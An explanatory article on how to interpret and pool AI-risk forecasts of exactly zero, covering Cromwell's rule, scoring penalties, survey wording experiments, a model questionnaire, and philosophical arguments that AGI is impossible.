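# Handling hypotheses that imply zero probability when aggregating AI risk forecasts

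## Why a forecast of exactly zero is a special case

AI risk forecasting means estimating how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction, and when AI capable of that might arrive. The estimates rely on people's judgement because there is no past frequency to count. They come from researchers who build AI systems, economists, policy specialists, and superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). Their answers differ widely, so anyone who wants a single figure has to combine them, which statisticians call pooling.

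Some of these people hold an impossibility theory, a claim that, if true, means the forecast event has zero probability. One theory is that no machine can match the human mind, so artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, will never exist. Another is that AGI could exist but could not overpower humanity. Someone who holds either theory may well put the chance of catastrophe at 0%, and someone who thinks AGI is impossible will answer "never" when asked when it will arrive.

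Suppose Ana forecasts a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century, and Ben forecasts 0%. The arithmetic mean of their forecasts is 5%. A common alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which for two forecasts means converting each probability to odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not), multiplying the odds, taking the square root and converting the result back to a probability. Ana's odds are 1/9 and Ben's are 0, so the product is 0 and the pooled probability is 0%. The same two forecasts therefore give 5% or 0% depending on the formula. If 99 forecasters said 10% and one said 0%, the arithmetic mean would be 9.9%, but the geometric mean of odds would still give 0%.

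### Probability, odds and conditions

What does Ana mean by 10%? The statistician Dennis Lindley gives a usable definition. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, compares two gambles for the same prize, one on the event and one on drawing a white ball at random from an urn. If a person has no preference between betting on the event and betting on an urn with *a* white balls and *b* black ones, then that person's probability for the event is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Ana's urn has one white ball and nine black. Ben's has no white ball at all, which means that he would not give a penny for a ticket on the catastrophe. (Lindley adds that the gamble only has meaning if somebody can eventually settle it. With human extinction one has to imagine the payout.)

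Odds express a probability on a different scale. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 10% is 1 to 9 and 50% is 1 to 1. Odds of *o* convert back to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*).

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. Suppose Ana gives a 50% chance to AGI arriving this century, and a 10% chance to AGI arriving and causing a catastrophe. Her probability of catastrophe given AGI is then 0.10/0.50, or 20%. Lindley explains this too as a bet, in which both sides get their stakes back if AGI never arrives. If Ben's zero comes from thinking AGI is impossible, his conditional probability would be 0/0, which is undefined, and he would be sure that both sides will get their stakes back.

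The law of total probability reverses the calculation. It splits the future into cases that cannot overlap, multiplies the probability of the event in each case by the probability of that case, and adds the results. If Ana thinks an AI catastrophe requires AGI, her sum is 0.20 × 0.50 for the worlds with AGI plus 0 × 0.50 for the worlds without it, which gives the 10% she started with. This is her unconditional forecast, the probability with nothing assumed.

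Under Bayes' rule, the odds of a claim after seeing evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times as likely to come up positive in people who have the disease as in people who don't. The prior odds of having the disease are 1 to 999, and a positive test raises them to 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%.

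### Cromwell's rule

A claim with a probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence. After evidence *E*, the new probability of a claim *T* is P(*E* given *T*) × P(*T*) / P(*E*), which is 0 if P(*T*) is 0. Lindley thought it unreasonably rigid to reason like this about matters of fact, and he proposed an extra requirement that if a quantity can take only a finite number of values, none of them should get a probability of zero. For a continuous quantity, such as a date, the corresponding requirement is that the probability density should not be zero anywhere.

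He suggested calling this Cromwell's rule. In 1650 Oliver Cromwell wrote to the Church of Scotland to talk it out of supporting Charles II, and asked its leaders to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* gives the usual modern statement that no event should get a probability of 0 or 1 unless logic alone shows it to be false or true.

Cook (2008), in *Musicians drunks and Oliver Cromwell*, illustrates the point with a drunk who claims that he can predict coin flips. Twenty correct calls in a row are about a million times more likely if he can predict flips than if he is guessing (2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576). If the claim has a prior probability of one in a million, twenty correct calls therefore bring it to roughly even odds, and forty make it almost certain. If the prior is zero, the probability stays at zero no matter how many flips he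 calls correctly.

Finite evidence also cannot move a forecaster from a nonzero probability to zero. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that a probability of zero corresponds to infinite log odds, so reaching it would take infinitely strong evidence. If Ben's zero concerns a matter of fact, then he did not get it by weighing evidence as Bayes' rule prescribes. He either started with it or rounded to it.

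Zero probabilities can also enter a forecast without anyone choosing them. Lindley imagines a scientist who models a long string of ones and zeros as tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, the model still gives a probability of one half that the next digit is a one, because it allows no other value for the coin's bias. The scientist can repair the model by letting the bias vary. But if the digits then alternate, the repaired model again gives a probability of about one half for the next digit, despite the obvious pattern. A further repair handles alternation but fails on a repeating pattern of three. Each model gave zero probability to the possibility that the next one allowed. Lindley advises continuing to use a simple model while its probability is near one, and being ready to abandon it when unexpected data come in.

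Lindley's rule against assigning probabilities of 0 or 1 makes an exception for statements that are logically true or false. Most people would give a probability of 0.1 that the millionth digit of pi is a 7, and after calculating the digit they could change that to exactly 0 or 1 without breaking the rule. According to Arbital, some writers would apply the rule to logical facts too. The exception matters for AI because some arguments that AGI is impossible start from mathematical theorems, although the step from a theorem to a claim about what machines will do is open to dispute.

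For anyone pooling forecasts, the most serious consequence of a zero is that it can make disagreement permanent. Lindley argues that two people who both avoid zeros will come to agree once they have seen enough suitable data. No experiment can bring them to agree if one of them is certain that the other's hypothesis is false. If Ben had answered 0.01%, he and Ana could at least name observations that ought to change both their forecasts.

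### The penalty for a wrong zero

Forecasting tournaments need a way to grade probabilities after the fact. The logarithmic score gives each forecaster a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. For a forecast of *p*, the penalty is −ln(*p*) if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. The score is "proper", which means that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they really believe. As *p* falls towards zero, −ln(*p*) grows without limit, so a forecast of exactly zero receives an infinite penalty if the event happens.

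The quadratic score is also proper, but milder. Lindley describes a version by the probabilist Bruno de Finetti, in which a forecast of *p* receives a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not.

| Forecast | Odds | Log penalty if the event happens | Log penalty if it does not | Quadratic penalty if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2.30 | 0.105 | 0.810 |
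| 1% | 1 to 99 | 4.61 | 0.010 | 0.980 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| 1 in a million | 1 to 999,999 | 13.82 | 0.000001 | 0.999998 |
| 0% | 0 to 1 | infinite | 0 | 1 |

A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.1% chance might report 0% for tidiness. If the event doesn't happen, which is nearly always the case, rounding lowers the penalty under the logarithmic score by a thousandth of a point. If it does happen, the penalty is infinite, and the forecaster's average penalty stays infinite however accurate their other forecasts are. Reporting 0.1% has an expected penalty of about 0.008.

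The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens, while the quadratic score barely distinguishes zero from 0.1%. The infinite penalty therefore depends on the scoring rule and does not by itself prove that forecasts of zero are irrational. The argument for the logarithmic score is that it treats a forecast of zero as a bet at unlimited odds, which is literally what it is. Nobody would be left to score a forecast after human extinction, so in that case the penalty only shows in advance how much a forecaster has risked on being right.

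### Small, zero, and zero if a theory is true

Three states of mind can all produce the answer "0%", and they call for different treatment.

A forecaster may think an event extremely unlikely, say one in a million, and write 0% because the difference seems too small to matter. Evidence can still change this person's mind, since doubling the odds twenty times would bring them to about even. A formula that pools odds can also use the forecast, provided that somebody records it as one in a million instead of 0%.

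A person may instead mean zero literally. Then their odds are 0 to 1, no evidence will change them, and the group's geometric mean of odds is 0% whatever everyone else forecasts.

The remaining case is the one most easily mistaken for a literal zero. A person holds a theory that rules the event out, and is confident in the theory but not certain of it. Call the theory *T* and the catastrophe *C*. By the law of total probability,

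P(*C*) = P(*C* given *T*) × P(*T*) + P(*C* given not-*T*) × P(not-*T*).

When a theory implies that a catastrophe cannot happen, a person's overall forecast should be exactly zero only if they are certain of the theory or think the catastrophe could not happen even if the theory were false. Someone who is 99% sure that AGI is impossible, but would put the risk at 10% if it were possible, has an unconditional forecast of 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1%. If they answer "0%", they have reported what the theory implies and left out their doubt about it.

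Treating a probable model as though it were true is an easy mistake to make, and in much of science it is harmless. Lindley shows that if a model has a probability of 1 − *e*, reasoning as though it were true shifts any probability by less than 2*e*. With the theory at 99%, the error must be below two percentage points, and here it is a tenth of one point. An error that small wouldn't matter in a forecast of tomorrow's rain. But the bound limits the absolute error, not the relative error, and with rare catastrophes the small remaining probability is the whole quantity of interest. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths.

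### Who the main surveys asked

Four projects that collect forecasts about advanced AI have had to deal with answers of this kind from real respondents.

Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* between November 2012 and May 2013: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and 100 of the most cited living authors in AI. They invited 549 people and received 170 replies, 72 of them from the AGI conferences.

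The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) goes to researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that it had 738 respondents from two venues in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 from six venues in October 2023. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of the 2023 questions repeat those from 2016 and 2022.

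The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Most of the experts specialised in the risks in question. The organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, published an assessment of the tournament's near-term accuracy in September 2025.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed its members in monthly waves since the summer of 2025. They are AI scientists, people in the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) is the panel's first full report. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

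## How to ask so that an answer of zero can be interpreted

A survey organiser can find out what someone means by 0% only while that person is still answering questions. Afterwards, a one-in-a-million estimate rounded to 0% looks the same in the data as a literal zero, so whoever pools the forecasts has to guess which was meant. Some answer forms also turn small probabilities into zeros, and others don't allow an answer of zero.

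### Boxes, sliders and minimum values

Suppose Ben puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1 in 10,000. On a form that accepts only whole percentages, he must choose between 0%, which would make the group's geometric mean of odds zero, and 1%, which is a hundred times his estimate. He will probably choose 0%, since it is closer. If the form accepts decimals, he can write 0.01%, but someone who types 0.7 may mean either 0.7% or 70%. Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad guarded against this ambiguity in *Forecasting digital minds takeoff scenarios Jan 2025* (2025), their questionnaire for experts on "digital minds" (computer systems capable of subjective experience). They asked for numbers between 0 and 100 and warned that they would read 0.7 as less than 1%.

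Sliders have a different weakness in that they may not separate events people consider impossible from events they consider nonsensical. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) showed this in *Shades of Zero*, using 70 sets of short event descriptions. For example, baking a cake inside an air fryer is improbable, baking one inside a freezer is impossible, and baking one inside a sigh makes no sense. When 149 Americans sorted such events into categories, they readily told the impossible from the nonsensical. But when people rated likelihood from 0 to 100, both kinds of event got ratings near zero, with no statistical difference between them. The same could happen with AGI. One person may think that no affordable computer will be powerful enough, while another thinks that a machine with understanding is a contradiction in terms. Both would set the slider to zero, but only the first has a reason to reconsider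 when computers improve.

Marking a line by hand is no better. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project in which specialists in oesophageal cancer marked probabilities on a horizontal line labelled only at 0, 0.5 and 1. They disliked having so little to go by, and when they put several marks on one line, they seemed to space them for looks. The project also tried lotteries, which are similar to the gambles Lindley uses to define probability. The specialists often found these hard to imagine because the situations were rare or unethical, and human extinction is both rare and unethical.

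Some forecasting platforms accept neither 0% nor 100%. This prevents infinite penalties under logarithmic scoring and makes every forecast usable in formulas that work with odds, but it also loses information. If the minimum is 1%, a person who thinks the probability is one in a million and a person who is certain the event is impossible both appear in the data at 1%, along with people who really mean 1%. A minimum of 0.1% reduces the distortion but still doesn't reveal who was certain. The platform has in effect already replaced the zeros, so an analyst can't try several replacements and compare the results.

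For risks below 1%, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies such as "1 in 20,000" may be more useful than percentages, which need decimals at that size. It advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators. This is awkward for a survey, because every respondent fills in a different X, but showing the equivalent percentage beside the box would help. No finite X gives a probability of zero, so somebody who thinks AGI is impossible has to invent an enormous number or leave the box empty. A "1 in X" question therefore needs a separate box for "impossible".

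### The wording experiment and the dispute about it

Asking for "1 in X" instead of a percentage can change answers by far more than rounding does. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports a survey, run alongside the XPT, that asked 912 college graduates about the same risks as the tournament. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These figures fell between the superforecasters' (1% and 0.38%) and the experts' (6% and 3%).

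The researchers then asked the same sample a different question. They showed people ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then asked them to fill in X in "1 in X". The median for human extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

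The cause of the drop is hard to identify because the second question both used a new format and supplied examples, mostly of famously rare events. The format may explain part of it. People generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%", so they would give a smaller probability in the "1 in X" format to express the same mild worry, but this alone probably doesn't explain a factor of 750,000. The examples seem a more likely cause. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger described a follow-up in which his team removed the least likely examples and found that several people chose the lowest number on offer, whatever it was. He thought they might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to convey that the risk was very low.

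A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed a way to separate the effect of the example events from the effect of the number format. One group would see rare events written as percentages (0.0003% for lightning), and another would see more common events, such as a die landing on 5, in the "1 in X" format. If the examples matter most, the group shown rare events should give lower estimates despite using percentages.

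Answers given as percentages can also be unreliable. Karger recalled Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, telling a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist about AI causing human extinction. When asked whether that meant a zero chance, she said it was not zero, maybe 15%. In the post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute says that people tend to treat a very small probability as 0% until somebody asks them to think about it, and then they overestimate it. If so, the same person could honestly answer 0% one day and 5% another.

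By September 2024 Karger's team had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters, but it had begun a larger study, led by Pavel Atanasov, of how best to ask about small probabilities. The study can ask about events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, to check which wording produces more accurate answers. After a few hundred people had made forecasts, some methods were doing better than others, but Karger did not yet know whether the difference would last.

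Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI surveys, addressed this in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. In 2023 the median ESPAI respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the version of the question, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Those figures would mean very little if 5% could stand for 1 in 15 million, but Grace thinks that unlikely. A researcher whose real guess is 0.0001% and who feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and she can't see how they would get to 5%. Many respondents gave much higher figures, and it would be strange if 50% were also a failed attempt to express a tiny number. She also points out that respondents who have thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines give similar or somewhat higher estimates than the rest. If seeing examples of rare events lowered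 estimates, she would expect more thought to lower them too. As far as she knew, the effect had "only been observed once", and even if it proved widespread, it would still be unclear which of the two answers was more reliable.

The argument from the high answers is her best one. The argument about whole numbers is weaker, because the median among Karger's graduates fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a change she finds hard to imagine. People who already worry about AI probably spend more time thinking about it, so comparing more and less thoughtful respondents cannot show how thinking changes an estimate. ESPAI's medians seem unlikely to be a product of rounding. We don't know whether researchers' estimates would also drop by several orders of magnitude after they saw a list of rare events, but a fairly cheap experiment could test this.

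In a footnote Grace makes a concession that matters more for zeros. She would not be surprised to learn that many people who entered 0% or 1% had a far smaller chance in mind, some minute fraction of one percent. She adds that this is irrelevant to the median and nearly irrelevant to the mean, which is true of the arithmetic mean but not of the geometric mean of odds. Suppose that 80 people answer 10% and 20 people enter 0%:

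| What the 20 people really believe | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 8.02% | 4.2% |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 8.00% | 1.1% |
| Exactly zero | 10% | 8.00% | 0% |

An organiser who plans to report only medians can therefore accept whole-number answer boxes, but anyone who wants to pool odds needs to know what respondents meant by zero.

### Asking for a date

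Questions about when AI will reach some milestone have the same problem, because a respondent who thinks it will never happen has no date to give. An organiser can fix a year and ask for the probability that the milestone arrives by then, or fix a probability and ask for the year. ESPAI randomly assigns each respondent to one of these versions. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as unaided machines accomplishing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away.

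With a fixed year, a sceptic can simply enter 0%. With a fixed probability, the sceptic needs a box for "never", and in one large survey there was none. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, questioned 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults in May 2024. They wanted to know when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. Half the respondents gave probabilities for 2024, 2034 and 2100. The others typed the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the analysts then left out every answer of 9999 or later. Everybody also estimated the chance that such a system will never exist:

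| Chance that AI never has subjective experience | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 520 | 769 |
| Lower quartile | 1% | 3% |
| Median | 10% | 25% |
| Mean | 28.67% | 37.07% |
| Upper quartile | 50% | 70% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority in each group is fairly sure that it will never happen. At least half of the US adults put the chance of "never" at 25% or more, so for them the chance of arrival can't reach 90% by any year. Yet among the adults who had to type a year, the median answer for 90% was 2075. The researchers' median was 2100, although at least a quarter of them put the chance of "never" at 50% or more. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the lack of a "never" option may have made these forecasts earlier and less reliable.

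The answers for fixed years are much more consistent with the answers to the "never" question. Researchers gave a mean probability of 61% by 2100 and 29% for "never", which leaves about 10% for later centuries. The public's answers leave about 5%.

A "never" option can also be ambiguous. Earlier in the questionnaire, Dreksler and colleagues asked for the earliest year in which an AI system would be more than 50% likely to have each of several mental capacities. The options were 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" and "never". Somebody who thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will ever have feelings cannot name such a year, so "never" is the only option that fits. But respondents were instructed to select "never" if they thought that AI would never have the capacity, so this answer could mean 40% or 0%. Separate options for "the probability will never reach 50%" and "this is impossible" would remove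 the ambiguity.

The researchers told respondents that 0% meant certainty that something is not the case or will never occur. At least a quarter of each group still entered 0% for the chance that an AI system had subjective experience in 2024. Some of them may have been certain, but a definition on an earlier screen is weak evidence that everyone used the number that way. Asking respondents for their reasons would help to settle this, and the survey included an open question about why such a system will or will not exist. However, the team removed the written answers from the data it planned to release, to protect respondents' anonymity, so outside analysts cannot use them to tell which zeros meant certainty.

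### Possible in principle, or merely never built

If a survey asks only how likely it is that anyone will ever make a conscious machine, a respondent who answers zero may think that such a machine is impossible, or that it is possible but nobody will make one. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, separated these beliefs by asking 67 experts how likely it is that digital minds are possible in principle, that anyone will ever create them, and that they will be created by particular years. The median answer was 90% for possibility in principle, 65% for creation by 2100 and 20% for creation by 2030. The figure for creation at any date was 73%, according to PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, an interview with Caviola.

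Taken at face value, these numbers divide a 27% chance of "never" into 10% for impossibility and 17% for minds that could exist but won't. The split is approximate because medians don't subtract exactly. The two parts respond to different evidence. A ban on the research, for example, would raise the 17% but not the 10%. The researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues gave "never" a mean probability of 29%, but that figure doesn't show how much of it comes from a theory of the mind and how much from a guess about what people will choose to build.

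Someone who believes that machines cannot be conscious may still believe that they can be dangerous. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether AI would need subjective experience to match skilled people at various tasks, including managing investments, helping to run a political campaign and developing scientific theories. There was no task for which a majority of the AI researchers said yes. An organiser interested in catastrophe should therefore ask whether the relevant capability is possible, rather than reuse a zero from a question about consciousness.

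### A model questionnaire

Caviola and Saad's order of questions can be adapted to AI risk. The version below uses AGI and human extinction, two terms the form would need to define.

| Item | Wording | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | Leaving aside whether anyone will choose to build it, how likely is it that AGI is possible at all, with any technology and at any date? | Percentage with decimals, or a box for "certainly impossible" |
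| 2. Arrival | Suppose that AGI is possible. How likely is it that someone builds it by the end of 2100? | Percentage with decimals |
| 3. Harm | Suppose that someone does build AGI by the end of 2100. How likely is it that AI causes human extinction by then? | Percentage with decimals |
| 4. Reason | (Only after an answer of 0% or "certainly impossible".) What is the main reason for your answer? | "I rounded down from about 1 in ___"; "It contradicts logic or the meaning of the words"; "It contradicts what we know of physics or biology"; "People will prevent it or choose not to do it"; other, in your own words |

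Ben, who used to answer 0%, might now give 1% for possibility, 50% for arrival and 20% for harm. Multiplying the three gives 0.1%, and an analyst can see that nearly all of his optimism comes from item 1. If he ticks "certainly impossible" instead, his answer to item 4 shows whether he is making a logical objection or a claim about the physical world. Cromwell's rule applies to claims about the physical world but may not apply to logical objections.

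Items 2 and 3 should go to everybody, including people who ticked "certainly impossible". Otherwise the estimate of how dangerous AGI would be comes only from people who think AGI is possible. Some of those who ticked "certainly impossible" will refuse to answer a question that assumes something they consider absurd, and the form should let them skip it without entering a zero. The rounding option in item 4 has a blank to fill in instead of a list of odds, because Karger's respondents tended to pick the lowest number on a list.

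The product of the three answers covers only catastrophes that follow AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible may still worry about terrorists using weaker systems, so an organiser who wants the total risk from AI needs another question about extinction without AGI. Breaking the question into stages may also change people's estimates. To check, the organiser could ask a random half of the sample a single direct question about extinction from AI by 2100 and compare the results, much as ESPAI varies its wording between random groups.

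Nobody seems to have measured how much each item adds to dropout, but two surveys of similar researchers allow a rough guess. ESPAI takes about 15 minutes, and AI Impacts reports that 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the last page. Dreksler and colleagues recruited AI researchers from the same publication venues and also offered $50. Their survey took a median of 30 minutes, and 86.3% finished it. If length explained the whole difference, each extra minute would raise dropout by a little over half a percentage point. The topics also differed, and the recorded times include breaks, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. At half a minute each, items 1 to 3 would each cause about 0.3% of respondents to drop out.

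Skipped questions are probably a bigger problem. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ESPAI question answered it, and the lowest rate for any question was 90%. An analyst can multiply the three probabilities only for people who answered all three. If people skipped at random, that would be 88% of the sample at the average rate and 73% at the lowest. The loss would be smaller than this because the same people tend to skip several questions.

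Most respondents never see item 4. For those who do, choosing from the list takes perhaps half a minute. A written explanation takes two or three minutes, which by the same rough rule would lose between one and two percent of the people who write one. Their answers most need explaining, so the written part should be optional and come after every numerical question. Longer exercises collect fuller reasons, but many more people drop out. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out of the XPT, which lasted for months and asked participants to write out their arguments.

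## Theories on which advanced AI or its risks are impossible

The reasons survey respondents give for answering 0% need to be sorted. A respondent may hold an impossibility theory, but may also have rounded down a small number, answered a different question from the one on the form, or objected to the question. Only an impossibility theory can justify a literal zero, and only for the event that the theory rules out. That event is often something other than a catastrophe.

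### Sorting zero answers by their reasons

An analyst can ask the following about each written reason, in this order, stopping at the first yes:

1. Does the reason criticise the question or the people asking it, without saying how likely the event is? Then the zero is a protest, and the analyst should record a missing answer.
2. Does the reason concern some other event, such as harm from today's chatbots? Then the person read the question differently. The zero belongs to that other event, and the answer to the real question is missing.
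3. Would the reason allow the event to happen with more time, more money or worse luck? Then the person has rounded, and the analyst should look for the unrounded number or ask for it.
4. Does the reason name something the event requires and deny that it can ever exist? Then the person holds an impossibility theory, and the analyst should write down exactly what it denies.

A blank, or a reason that fits none of these, goes into a separate group of unexplained zeros.

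The most useful way to distinguish a belief that AGI is impossible from a belief that it is centuries away is to consider whether the forecast depends on the date. Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away would raise their forecast if the form asked about 2500 instead of 2100, while someone who thinks AGI is a contradiction in terms would enter 0% for both years. Words such as "never" and "can't" are weaker evidence, since people also use them about things they merely don't expect.

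Field (2025) asked 111 AI researchers and engineers how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, and printed some of their written remarks in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe). The remarks did not accompany answers of zero, but they are useful for practice because they resemble what people write next to such answers.

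One respondent complained that a text about AI risk offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". If this comment accompanied a 0% forecast, the forecast would look like a protest, but the respondent might instead think the risk is low because nobody has shown otherwise. Only a follow-up question could settle this. Another respondent wrote that the most pressing current risk was corporations using AI unethically. This answers a question about priorities, so it counts as a different reading of the forecasting question. A third respondent thought that neural techniques, including large language models (the systems behind chatbots), could never produce AGI. This is an impossibility theory, but it covers only one family of methods, so someone who holds it still has to estimate how likely other methods are to work.

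If the group plans to use the geometric mean of odds, it is worth having two people sort the answers independently, because one misclassified comment can bring the whole forecast to 0%.

The theories that remain after the sorting rule out different conditions for an AI catastrophe. A capable enough system has to exist, something has to direct it towards harm, and nothing in the wider order of the world can prevent that harm. Some people would add that the system has to be conscious.

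### The system cannot exist: Gödel's theorem

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for simple arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. He constructed a formula that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this formula". If the rules proved it, they would contradict themselves. So if the rules are consistent, they cannot prove the formula, which means it is true.

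The philosopher John Lucas (1961) argues in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that no machine is a complete model of a mind. He reasons that any machine has a finite set of rules and starting assumptions, so whatever it can produce as true corresponds to what some formal system can prove. That system has a Gödel formula, which the machine cannot produce, but a person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the formula is true. Programmers could add the missing formula, but they would then have a different machine with a different missing formula.

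But Gödel's reasoning shows the formula to be true only if the system is consistent, so to outdo the machine, a person has to know that its rules are consistent. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if people are such systems, they cannot prove theirs. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might simply be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent system can prove anything. This fairly describes how people behave, but it doesn't show that they have no undiscovered contradictions.

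The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes a further objection from the philosopher Paul Benacerraf. He argued that the rules of a human mind may be so complicated that nobody could ever work out their Gödel formula, in which case people could not outdo a machine that ran on the same rules. Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and computers, could help find the formula.

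The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument, and his 1994 version works by contradiction. Suppose a formal system *F* captures all my mathematical reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, so *F* is sound, and so is the larger system made of *F* plus the statement that I am *F*. I can therefore see that the larger system's Gödel formula is true. But the larger system cannot prove that formula, although it is supposed to capture everything I can see to be true. So no formal system captures my reasoning.

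Critics dispute the claim that people know their own reasoning is sound. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that this claim alone leads to a contradiction. The computer scientist Drew McDermott points to Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, whose error went undetected until 1890. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that the errors differ from truths mathematicians regard as "unassailable". McDermott finds "unassailable" too vague to support the argument.

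Even if Lucas is right, and there is zero probability that a rule-following machine will ever reproduce every ability of a human mind, he accepted that machines could outdo people in nearly all respects. He called the question they cannot answer "niggling" and even "trivial". HLMI, as the surveys define it, has to do people's work, which hardly ever requires recognising one's own Gödel formula. The argument therefore gives no reason to assign zero probability to either HLMI or an AI catastrophe. Lucas even allowed that a complicated enough construction might begin to have "a mind of its own", although he would no longer have called it a machine.

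### The system cannot exist: the mathematics of complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make the broader claim that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They start from the premise that human intelligence belongs to a complex system, whose range of possible states keeps changing and whose behaviour depends on context and on tiny differences in its starting point. Engineers, they argue, can build a machine to meet a requirement only if they have a mathematical model that predicts what it will do. Because mathematics describes regularities and complex systems are too irregular for any such model, they conclude that nobody can engineer a human-level intelligence.

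The philosopher Bill Rapaport objects that an approximation of human intelligence might be good enough. Landgrebe and Smith reply that they never demanded a perfect copy. They say science cannot model even a parrot solving an unfamiliar problem, at any level of exactness.

Their premise about engineering looks the weakest, because engineers can train an AI system on a task without a model of how people do it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than humans do, but they deny that it is intelligent, because they reserve the word for coping with new kinds of situations. A forecaster of catastrophes has to consider what a system can do, whether or not they would call it intelligent. If the argument works, it sets the probability of AGI in their sense to zero but leaves open how much damage a capable system without that kind of intelligence could cause. Fjelland's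 title, *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*, combines disbelief in AGI with concern about what computers could do without it.

### The system cannot exist: a theorem about learning

A more recent argument concerns AI built by training a program on examples of human behaviour. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a thought experiment in which an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw error-free examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program, no longer than a given limit, whose responses are human-like slightly more often than chance. If a situation allows ten responses and people might choose either of two, chance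 is 20%, and the program has to do only slightly better than that. The required margin can shrink as the situations get longer, but no faster than 1/*n*^*d*, where *n* is their length and *d* is a fixed number.

According to the theorem, this task is intractable because the time and data it requires grow so fast with the complexity of the situations that no method could succeed at a realistic scale.

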